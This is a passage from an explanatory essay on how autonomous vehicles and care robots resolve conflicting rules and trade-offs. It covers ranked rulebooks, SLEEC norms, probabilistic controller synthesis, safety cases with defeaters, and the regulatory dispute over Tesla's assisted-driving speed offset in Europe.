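A planner has to find a good trajectory among countless possible ones, not just compare three. The planner in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first tries to enforce every rule, using barrier functions like those in the motorway filter. If no trajectory obeys them all, it relaxes the lowest-ranking group of rules and tries again. If that fails, it relaxes the next group instead, then both together, and so on upwards. It still keeps violations of the relaxed rules as small as it can. With a dozen groups, it could have to try as many as 4,096 combinations.

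They tried this with eight rules on three simulated streets containing parked cars, moving cars and pedestrians. No trajectory obeyed all eight rules on any of the streets, but relaxing the minimum speed rule was enough each time. On the third street, the car then stopped behind a parked vehicle, just as the robotaxi does behind the van. The planner had followed the ranking correctly, but Xiao and colleagues thought the result might be undesirable, so they relaxed the lane-keeping rule as well, and the car drove round the parked vehicle.

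The same method can grade a trajectory from another source. The trajectory fails if the planner finds a better one. All three hand-drawn trajectories failed. On scales from 0 to 1, the third violated clearance from moving vehicles by 0.01 and lane keeping by 0.025. The planner's alternative kept the required clearance, but violated lane keeping by 0.028 and minimum speed by 0.742. Under a strict priority order, the 0.01 improvement in clearance outweighs all the lost speed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that even a slightly better alternative fails a trajectory, and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would prompt a closer look.

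Penlington and colleagues instead use shrinking weights, and their results depend heavily on how fast the weights shrink. In a toy problem with two rules and 10,000 starting points, the search reached the best solution from only 2.5% of the starting points when the weights shrank exponentially. A slower schedule raised this to 73.5%, and a still slower one to 100%. If the lower rule's weight shrinks too soon, the rule can no longer pull the search away from a mediocre solution.

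They then tested the method on recorded traffic from Waymo's public data, with five rules. It tied with the usual approach, optimising one rule at a time, in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In two of the others, the usual approach drove the car off the road and stopped there. In 15 variants of a scenario in which another car cuts in and brakes for a traffic jam, the new method did better in 13, mostly by changing lane. (Arriving on time outranks lane keeping in this rulebook, so the car has a reason not to wait.)

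The strict order holds only in the limit, though, and a car has to stop calculating after a fraction of a second. After 480 steps of the schedule used in the driving tests, the top rule counts about 2.2 times as much as the second and 22 times as much as the fifth. These are ordinary weights, and not very steep ones. Across the 15 variants, the average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was 0.0038 with the new method and 0.00006 with the old one. Judged by the strict order, the new method did worse on average, although one or two bad runs may account for this. In one variant, the other car pushed the robot car onto the hard shoulder.

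### Norms with exceptions

People usually state norms with exceptions rather than as a ranked list. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a format for such norms called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has roughly this form:

*when [event] and [condition], then [response] within [time], unless [exception], in which case [other response].*

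*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a rule for a healthcare robot that would also suit the one that helps disabled people dress at home. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. If the undressed user is highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the last exception applies and the curtains open. The order of the exceptions therefore ranks relief from distress above privacy, and privacy above doing as the user asks, but only for curtains. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such exceptions as ways to prioritise or limit principles depending on the context. A nurse could read and object to this rule more easily than a table of weights.

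Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users all contribute rules, so the rules often clash. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives them a precise logical form that standard reasoning software can process. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe tools that look for four kinds of fault:

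- **Conflict:** the robot cannot always obey both of two rules.
- **Redundancy:** obeying one rule always means obeying another.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules permit something that people want to prevent.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules forbid something that the robot is meant to do.

One of the tools compares rules in pairs, and another examines the whole set. Some faults appear only in the whole set. Suppose the dressing robot has to ask aloud before touching the user, may not speak while the user is on the phone, and must start dressing the user within five minutes if the room is cold. If the room is cold during a ten-minute phone call, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

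Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires it to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user refuses, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If the user refuses and the alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth.

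The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but the robot might still have to keep quiet about a fire for most of a minute because its user had refused help after a fall. An exception for fire seems better, and in the description of the finished robot, the alarm does override the refusal. The software can show that two rules clash, but people have to judge whether the repair is good.

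Checking the whole set of rules revealed a worse fault. The robot could not call without the user's agreement, so it would never make a call on behalf of an unconscious person. The revised rule applies this ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to tell, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect an answer. The logic is now sound, but if the network mistakes a groan for a reply, the robot might fail to call and the person could die.

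The rules also rely on stand-ins for values. This robot's rules use spoken agreement as a stand-in for autonomy, although some users may agree to things they have not understood. "Highly distressed" needs a similar stand-in, perhaps tone of voice, but a stoical user might never trigger it.

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks methods for settling conflicts between values and for deciding when a set of rules is complete. They would cancel the robot if the people involved couldn't agree on the rules, and would count that as a good outcome. This is a sensible default for a new device, but cancellation also hurts a disabled person who has to wait an hour for a carer to help them dress.

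### Verified limits and a choice of designs

Unlike the rules so far, some requirements include probabilities, such as "no collision in at least 90% of journeys". Probabilistic model checking deals with these. Engineers describe the system as a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and a program calculates how likely the system is to meet the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains that such programs can also search for a controller that meets the requirement. But if the system sees only part of its surroundings and its task has no fixed end, no algorithm can always find the best controller. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, mentions a planner of this kind for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, and lists learned components among the field's open challenges.

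Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, take on that challenge with a simulated robot that travels between waypoints, for example in a warehouse. At each waypoint there is an 80% chance that another machine is nearby, and a nearby machine has a 25% chance of being on a collision course. A neural network predicts whether it is, and the controller decides whether to go or to wait five seconds and look again. The controller has to satisfy

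*P(no collision before the journey is done) ≥ 0.9,*

and, within that limit, offer the best available trade-offs between safety and time.

They first measured the network's mistakes on 49,000 test cases. In 28,843 of them the network was confident, meaning it gave its answer a probability of at least 80%. In these cases it recognised 93% of real collision courses and raised a false warning in 5% of safe cases. When it was not confident, it recognised 89% but raised a false warning in half of the safe cases. A controller can therefore treat a confident answer differently from an unconfident one.

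The table below applies these figures to five simple waiting rules in a simplified version of the model. It covers one leg of the journey, which takes about ten seconds without waiting.

| Waiting rule | Legs without a collision | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 80.0% | 10.5 s | Fails the limit |
| Wait after a confident warning | 86.9% | 10.8 s | Fails the limit |
| Wait after any warning | 97.2% | 12.3 s | On the list |
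| Go only after a confident all-clear | 98.8% | 14.0 s | On the list |
| Wait after any warning, otherwise toss a coin | 97.9% | 16.3 s | Safe enough, but worse than the row above on both counts |

The two rules on the list are Pareto-optimal, so somebody has to decide whether preventing 1.6 collisions per hundred legs is worth 1.7 seconds on every leg. The published method does the same with 14,641 candidate controllers, generated by varying four waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1, and the model checker discards those that break the limit. Controllers that used the network's confidence achieved better trade-offs than those without it, and adding a second check on the network's answers improved them again. When the group assumed that the network was always right, the predictions no longer matched what the controllers achieved.

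This divides the work well. The limit is explicit, the computer removes designs that nobody should want, and people choose among the rest knowing what each one gives up. A council or a hospital has much more to discuss this way than it would with a set of weights.

But the guarantee covers only what is in the model. The requirement applies to a whole journey, while the published model describes a single waypoint. Over ten legs, the two rules on the list would avoid collisions in only 76% and 89% of journeys, so both would fail the requirement. The model also treats each new look as independent of the last, but a machine that has broken down in the robot's path will still be there five seconds later, and a network that overlooked it once will probably overlook it again.

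Other road users are harder to model than warehouse machines. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) give simulated cars ten driving rules in ranked tiers and a protocol for taking turns. They prove that the cars never collide if every vehicle follows the protocol and knows what its neighbours intend to do, a condition that no street with human drivers meets. They also prove that every car eventually reaches its destination, but only in sparse traffic, which few city streets have at rush hour.

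Conditions can also change after the check. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, study nearly the same robot as Calinescu and Imrie's group. Their chosen controller had a 93.51% probability of avoiding a collision, above the required minimum of 90%. The robot then met situations unlike those in the network's training data, and the network missed 92% of collision courses instead of 5%. The same calculation now gave 78.78%, slightly below the 80% the robot would achieve by ignoring the network and never waiting.

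These figures also illustrate a more ordinary way for a model to go wrong. Recalculating from the stated probabilities reproduces both exactly if the model counts a robot as having collided when it waits for another machine, looks again and finds the machine gone. The likely cause is a marker for "on a collision course" that stays set when it should be cleared. Without this error, the results would be 98.7% and 79.1%. The error makes the robot look less safe than it is, but one that made it look safer would have been just as hard to notice in the program's output.

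Fan and Lin's remedy is to monitor the network, retrain it when its accuracy falls below 90%, and calculate a new controller from the new error rates. A second copy of the system does this while the first keeps working. Over about 150,000 simulated steps in each of two experiments, the repaired robots averaged 90.5% and 91.3% safety, against 78.6% and 82.5% without repairs. The method learns from recorded mistakes, which is tolerable when a collision causes only a dent and a delay, but much less so for a robotaxi. Each repair also replaces both the network and the controller, so the robot may soon be running a design that was not among the options people chose from.

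## Whether an outsider can review the trade-off

Someone outside the company can check why developers chose one design over another only if the developers write down their reasons. In an ordinary safety case, developers explain why the finished system is acceptably safe, but they don't have to include those reasons. They may leave out a safer version that they rejected for being too slow.

### Trade-offs in a dependability case

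In *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, Despotou and Kelly look for a way to include qualities other than safety in the case. They use "dependability" as a collective term for the qualities that let people rely on a system, and they accept that different stakeholders will want different qualities included. The simplest dependability case has a top claim that the system is acceptably dependable, supported by a separate claim for each quality, such as that the system is acceptably safe, secure or fast. Each claim needs its own definition of "acceptably", and the case also states the stakeholders' priorities.

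Despotou and Kelly think this version is inadequate because a reader can't see where the claims compete. In civil aviation, for example, safety and availability often conflict. Some conflicts are obvious from the requirements, while others appear only when engineers choose a design that helps one quality and harms another. The definitions also depend on each other, since what counts as acceptably safe may depend on how fast and how secure the system has to be.

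In *An Argument Based Approach for Assessing Design Alternatives and Facilitating Trade-offs*, Despotou and Kelly (2006) turn this into a method. ALARP weighs safety only against cost, so they extend it to qualities such as reliability and performance. Developers may weaken one goal to help another if they can show that the gain outweighs the loss, and if the weakened goal stays within an acceptable range. Despotou and Kelly call the result the "least worse acceptable compromise". Developers document each step, including how every design option affects every quality.

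Bate (2008), in *Systematic approaches to understanding and evaluating design trade-offs*, uses the same notation earlier, during design, to record the open choices, the assumptions and the weights. Bate had worked on critical embedded systems, where one decision, such as how to catch software that runs late, could affect the whole design. Existing methods did little to record the reasons for such decisions, which made the systems harder to maintain. With a written record, a reviewer can try different weights and see whether the choice changes, though recording the weights doesn't make them right.

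### The threshold of a pedestrian detector

Take the score at which the robotaxi's pedestrian detector makes the car brake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 adults and 1,000 children get in the car's way in every million miles. The car injures everyone the detector misses, and one needless hard stop in 10,000 injures somebody in the car behind. The developers compare four thresholds:

| Threshold | Adults missed per million miles | Children missed per million miles | Needless hard stops per million miles | Total injuries per million miles |
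|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 9,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4,000 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 5.6 |

The company has set two limits per million miles: at most 2 missed children and at most 5,000 needless hard stops. It chooses 0.3, and its record of the decision might look like this:

- Claim: on residential streets in daylight, a threshold of 0.3 is an acceptable compromise between detecting pedestrians and avoiding needless braking.
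- Rejected options: 0.5 misses too many children, and 0.2 brakes needlessly too often. 0.4 meets both limits but causes 0.8 more injuries per million miles.
- Evidence: recorded encounters with adults and children, and a count of hard stops on test drives when nothing was in the way.
- Assumption: a needless hard stop injures someone once in 10,000 times.
- Finding that would reopen the decision: needless stops injure someone more than once in 2,000 times. Above that rate, 0.4 would cause fewer injuries than 0.3.

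A careful reviewer would notice that a threshold of 0.2 causes slightly fewer injuries than the one the company chose. The company rejected 0.2 because of the company's limit on needless stops. If that limit exists for passengers' comfort, the company has accepted one extra injury per 10 million miles in return for a smoother ride.

This may be defensible, particularly because the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. If one needless stop in 8,000 injured someone, rather than one in 10,000, 0.3 would be the safer of the two. But a reviewer who knew only that the detector "meets both limits" would have had no reason to ask about it.

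### Defeaters and safety performance indicators

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguish doubts about the claim itself, about the evidence, and about the reasoning that connects them. For the detector, these might be:

- During a trial, the detector missed a child on a scooter.
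- The engineers made most of the recordings in summer, when people wear lighter clothes.
- The tests score single images, but a car that misses someone in one image may still detect them in the next.

The developers have to answer each doubt or openly accept that it remains. An answer can also stop being true. Suppose the engineers dismissed a doubt about dark streets because the robotaxis ran only in daylight. If the company later starts an evening service, anyone who checks the record will find that the answer no longer holds. In 2025, Gohar and colleagues published a taxonomy of real-world defeaters, which reviewers can use as a checklist, though it helps less with doubts nobody has had before.

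A safety performance indicator is a measure with a threshold, used to test a claim while the system is in service. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on these indicators. For the detector, the company could count needless hard stops and missed pedestrians.

An outside reviewer needs to know the rates of both needless stops and missed pedestrians. Suppose engineers retrain the detector, which slightly changes what a score of 0.3 means, and needless stops fall from 4,000 to 2,000 per million miles. The new detector may be better, or it may miss more pedestrians. Raising the old detector's threshold to 0.4 would have reduced needless stops by the same amount, but the detector would have missed one more pedestrian per million miles.

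The company would also notice a change in needless stops much sooner than a change in missed pedestrians. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day makes about 400 needless stops a day, so a change would be visible almost immediately. If missed pedestrians rose from 1.7 to 2.7 per million miles, a standard statistical test would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the rise after 100 days. The company also needs a way to find the misses, such as checking the detector against a second sensor.

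### Whether safety cases lead to better decisions

In 2011, Leveson, the MIT engineer who explains accidents as failures to enforce constraints, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

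The loss of the Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan supports her. Fourteen people died after a fire on board. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". There was also an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but according to Haddon-Cave it approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

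Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Defenders of safety cases can likewise reply that the Nimrod team did the job badly. That is a fair point about one aircraft, but it is less convincing because, as Habli and colleagues concede, nobody has shown that well-made safety cases lead to better decisions.

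Defeaters are a better reply to Leveson because they require engineers to look for reasons the system may be unsafe. They don't solve the problem entirely, since the company usually decides which doubts to record and when it has answered them.

Some researchers have proposed calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, reviewed these methods in 2017 and showed that the methods can give implausible results. Supporters had mostly offered worked examples rather than experiments. A calculated confidence of 99% should therefore not reassure a reviewer.

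The evidence against safety cases is also limited, because much of it comes from accidents, and public inquiries don't cover aircraft that didn't crash. A fairer test would give several teams of reviewers the same flawed design, with a safety case for half the teams and only the test reports for the other half, and count the flaws each team found.

### Tesla's European approval

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. The driver does not have to hold the wheel but remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system provisional approval on 10 April 2026.

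The system does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, so Tesla needed an EU exemption for new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the applicant must show at least as much safety as the existing rules provide. Other member states may recognise the Dutch approval or wait for a vote by a committee of all 27.

Much of the dispute concerned a setting called the speed offset, which let the driver set the car to go up to 50% above the limit it had detected. Traficom reports two reasons for the setting. The car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and Tesla says that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers do not. Traficom adds that the setting makes deliberate speeding possible, although drivers can speed in any car.

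Sweden's Trafikverket objected, in line with Vision Zero's maximum of 30 km/h near pedestrians. *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (trend.at, 2026) describes a letter of 30 April in which the agency proposed voting against approval unless Tesla switched off the function.

In a 30 km/h zone, an offset of 50% allows 45 km/h. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 10 metres if it reacts in half a second and brakes hard. After the same distance, a car that started at 45 km/h would still be travelling at 38 km/h. With an offset of 10%, the car would start at 33 km/h and still be travelling at 16 km/h.

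In talks with Tesla in September, Germany's transport minister settled on letting FSD exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. The ministry's view is that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). RDW approved the cut from 50% to 10% on 3 November at Tesla's request (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the speed offset now also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and that drivers must hold the wheel when driving faster than 130 km/h.

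The committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval requires the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, which had objected to the speeds and the monitoring of drivers, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. About a dozen countries have already approved the system nationally, but Jakobi writes that those approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails. He reported on 2 December that the European Commission still expected further technical changes before approval.

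### Who decides which goals are adjustable

Trafikverket wanted the speed limit to be a hard constraint. Tesla's original design made it a soft one and let the driver choose how far to exceed it. The German compromise keeps it soft but allows the car to exceed it by much less.

The compromise also undermines one reason for the offset. If the car misreads a 50 km/h sign as 30, an offset of 50% lets it drive at 45 km/h, close to the real limit, but an offset of 10% lets it drive at only 33 km/h. The smaller offset does little to correct for misread signs, so the case for it depends mostly on traffic flow. Better traffic flow is a plausible benefit, but a reviewer would want to know how large it is and how many more pedestrians would get hurt.

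The decision may also affect other manufacturers. Traficom explains that if the EU authorises the exemption, the Commission must adapt the general rules, and every manufacturer will be able to use the same technology in about two years. A margin that one company negotiated could therefore become standard across the industry.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group in Brussels, objects to how the EU is making this decision. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) complains of "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors". The committee consists of member states' representatives, so elected governments are ultimately responsible for it, but the public can't easily find out what those representatives said about, for example, cyclists.

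Outsiders can at least check how fast the cars drive. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road safety group tried the system around Brussels. The system broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to overtake cyclists illegally. The group published its results before Tesla reduced the offset, so someone should repeat the test.

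### Who may see the evidence

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW did over 1,000 of its own test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, which were compared with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, and it now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

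RDW does not publish the details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, and it says it is as open as the law allows. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) describes emails in which Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep documents about the review confidential. It also cites an earlier Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators inflated U.S. safety figures. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures.

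Human drivers would have only about four injury crashes in 1.8 million kilometres at the rate Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 per million miles. That is too few to show a modest difference in safety, so RDW presumably relied on other measures, such as how often drivers had to intervene, but it has not told the public which ones.

RDW also states that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands after the approval "without any relevant incidents". At Waymo's rate for human drivers, there would have been about 56 injury crashes over that distance. That rate comes from American city streets, and many of the Dutch kilometres were probably on safer roads, but even a tenth of it would mean five or six injury crashes. The system and its drivers may be remarkably safe together, or "relevant" may exclude many incidents, such as crashes that were someone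 else's fault. RDW's statement also leaves unclear whether the system was switched on for the whole distance.

In a letter for national transport ministers, ETSC writes that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that correct use of the system improves road safety. It adds that US investigators are examining the American version for running red lights.

RDW's defence has some merit. A regulator that has tested a system for 18 months knows far more about it than someone who reads a summary, and manufacturers might share less information if they expected the regulator to publish it. But RDW could define a "relevant incident" without revealing how the software works.

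Traficom has shown that an authority can be fairly open. In its June statement, it took a positive view of the system overall but also listed doubts. For example, a driver may have to grab a steering wheel that is already turning, and the car may overtake on hilly, winding roads where its cameras can't see far ahead. These doubts are effectively defeaters, and publishing them revealed no important trade secrets.

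Governments could argue about the speed offset because it was a visible setting with a number. Other trade-offs are hidden inside the software. No menu shows how high the estimated probability of a pedestrian must be before the car brakes, so a minister is unlikely to object to the threshold Tesla chose.

### What a reviewer would need

To judge a trade-off like the detector's threshold, an outside reviewer needs at least:

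- the goals and limits, and who set them;
- definitions of the measures, including what counts as an incident;
- the main options that the developers rejected, with their results and the reasons;
- results for each type of road and group of road users, with the distance driven and the software version;
- the assumptions and unanswered doubts;
- the indicators in service, and the results that would reopen the decision.

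A reviewer doesn't need the source code or the network's weights, but does need some sensitive information. Competitors could judge how good the detector is from the results for rejected thresholds, for example. An independent reviewer could read those results in confidence and publish the conclusions. ETSC wants a similar process after crashes, with independent investigations like those in aviation and published findings, because a fault in one car's software affects every car that runs the same software.

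Current vehicle rules require much less:

| Rules | What the manufacturer must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Reports of certain crashes; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | The regulator, and the public except for details withheld as confidential |
| UN Regulation 171 | Technical documents for approval, then regular reports | The approval authority |
| EU exemption for new technology | Evidence of at least equivalent safety | The approval authority, with the Commission and member states reviewing the case |
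| UN regulation on automated driving (draft) | A safety case | The approval authority |

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to publish the options it rejected or its reasons. The American crash reports come closest to giving the public evidence about outcomes, but nobody can calculate crash rates from them without mileage data.

Claims Journal reports that the US regulator wants its planned driving tests to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. If the regulator publishes the test methods, outsiders could repeat the tests to check whether a car meets a limit, but not whether the limit is sensible.

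Even governments may not get the full list. According to ETSC, a Swiss representative asked at a meeting on 1 July whether RDW would analyse the in-service data for countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered only that it would contact a country's authorities if something happened there. France has since asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads, which could give the French government figures to compare with RDW's.
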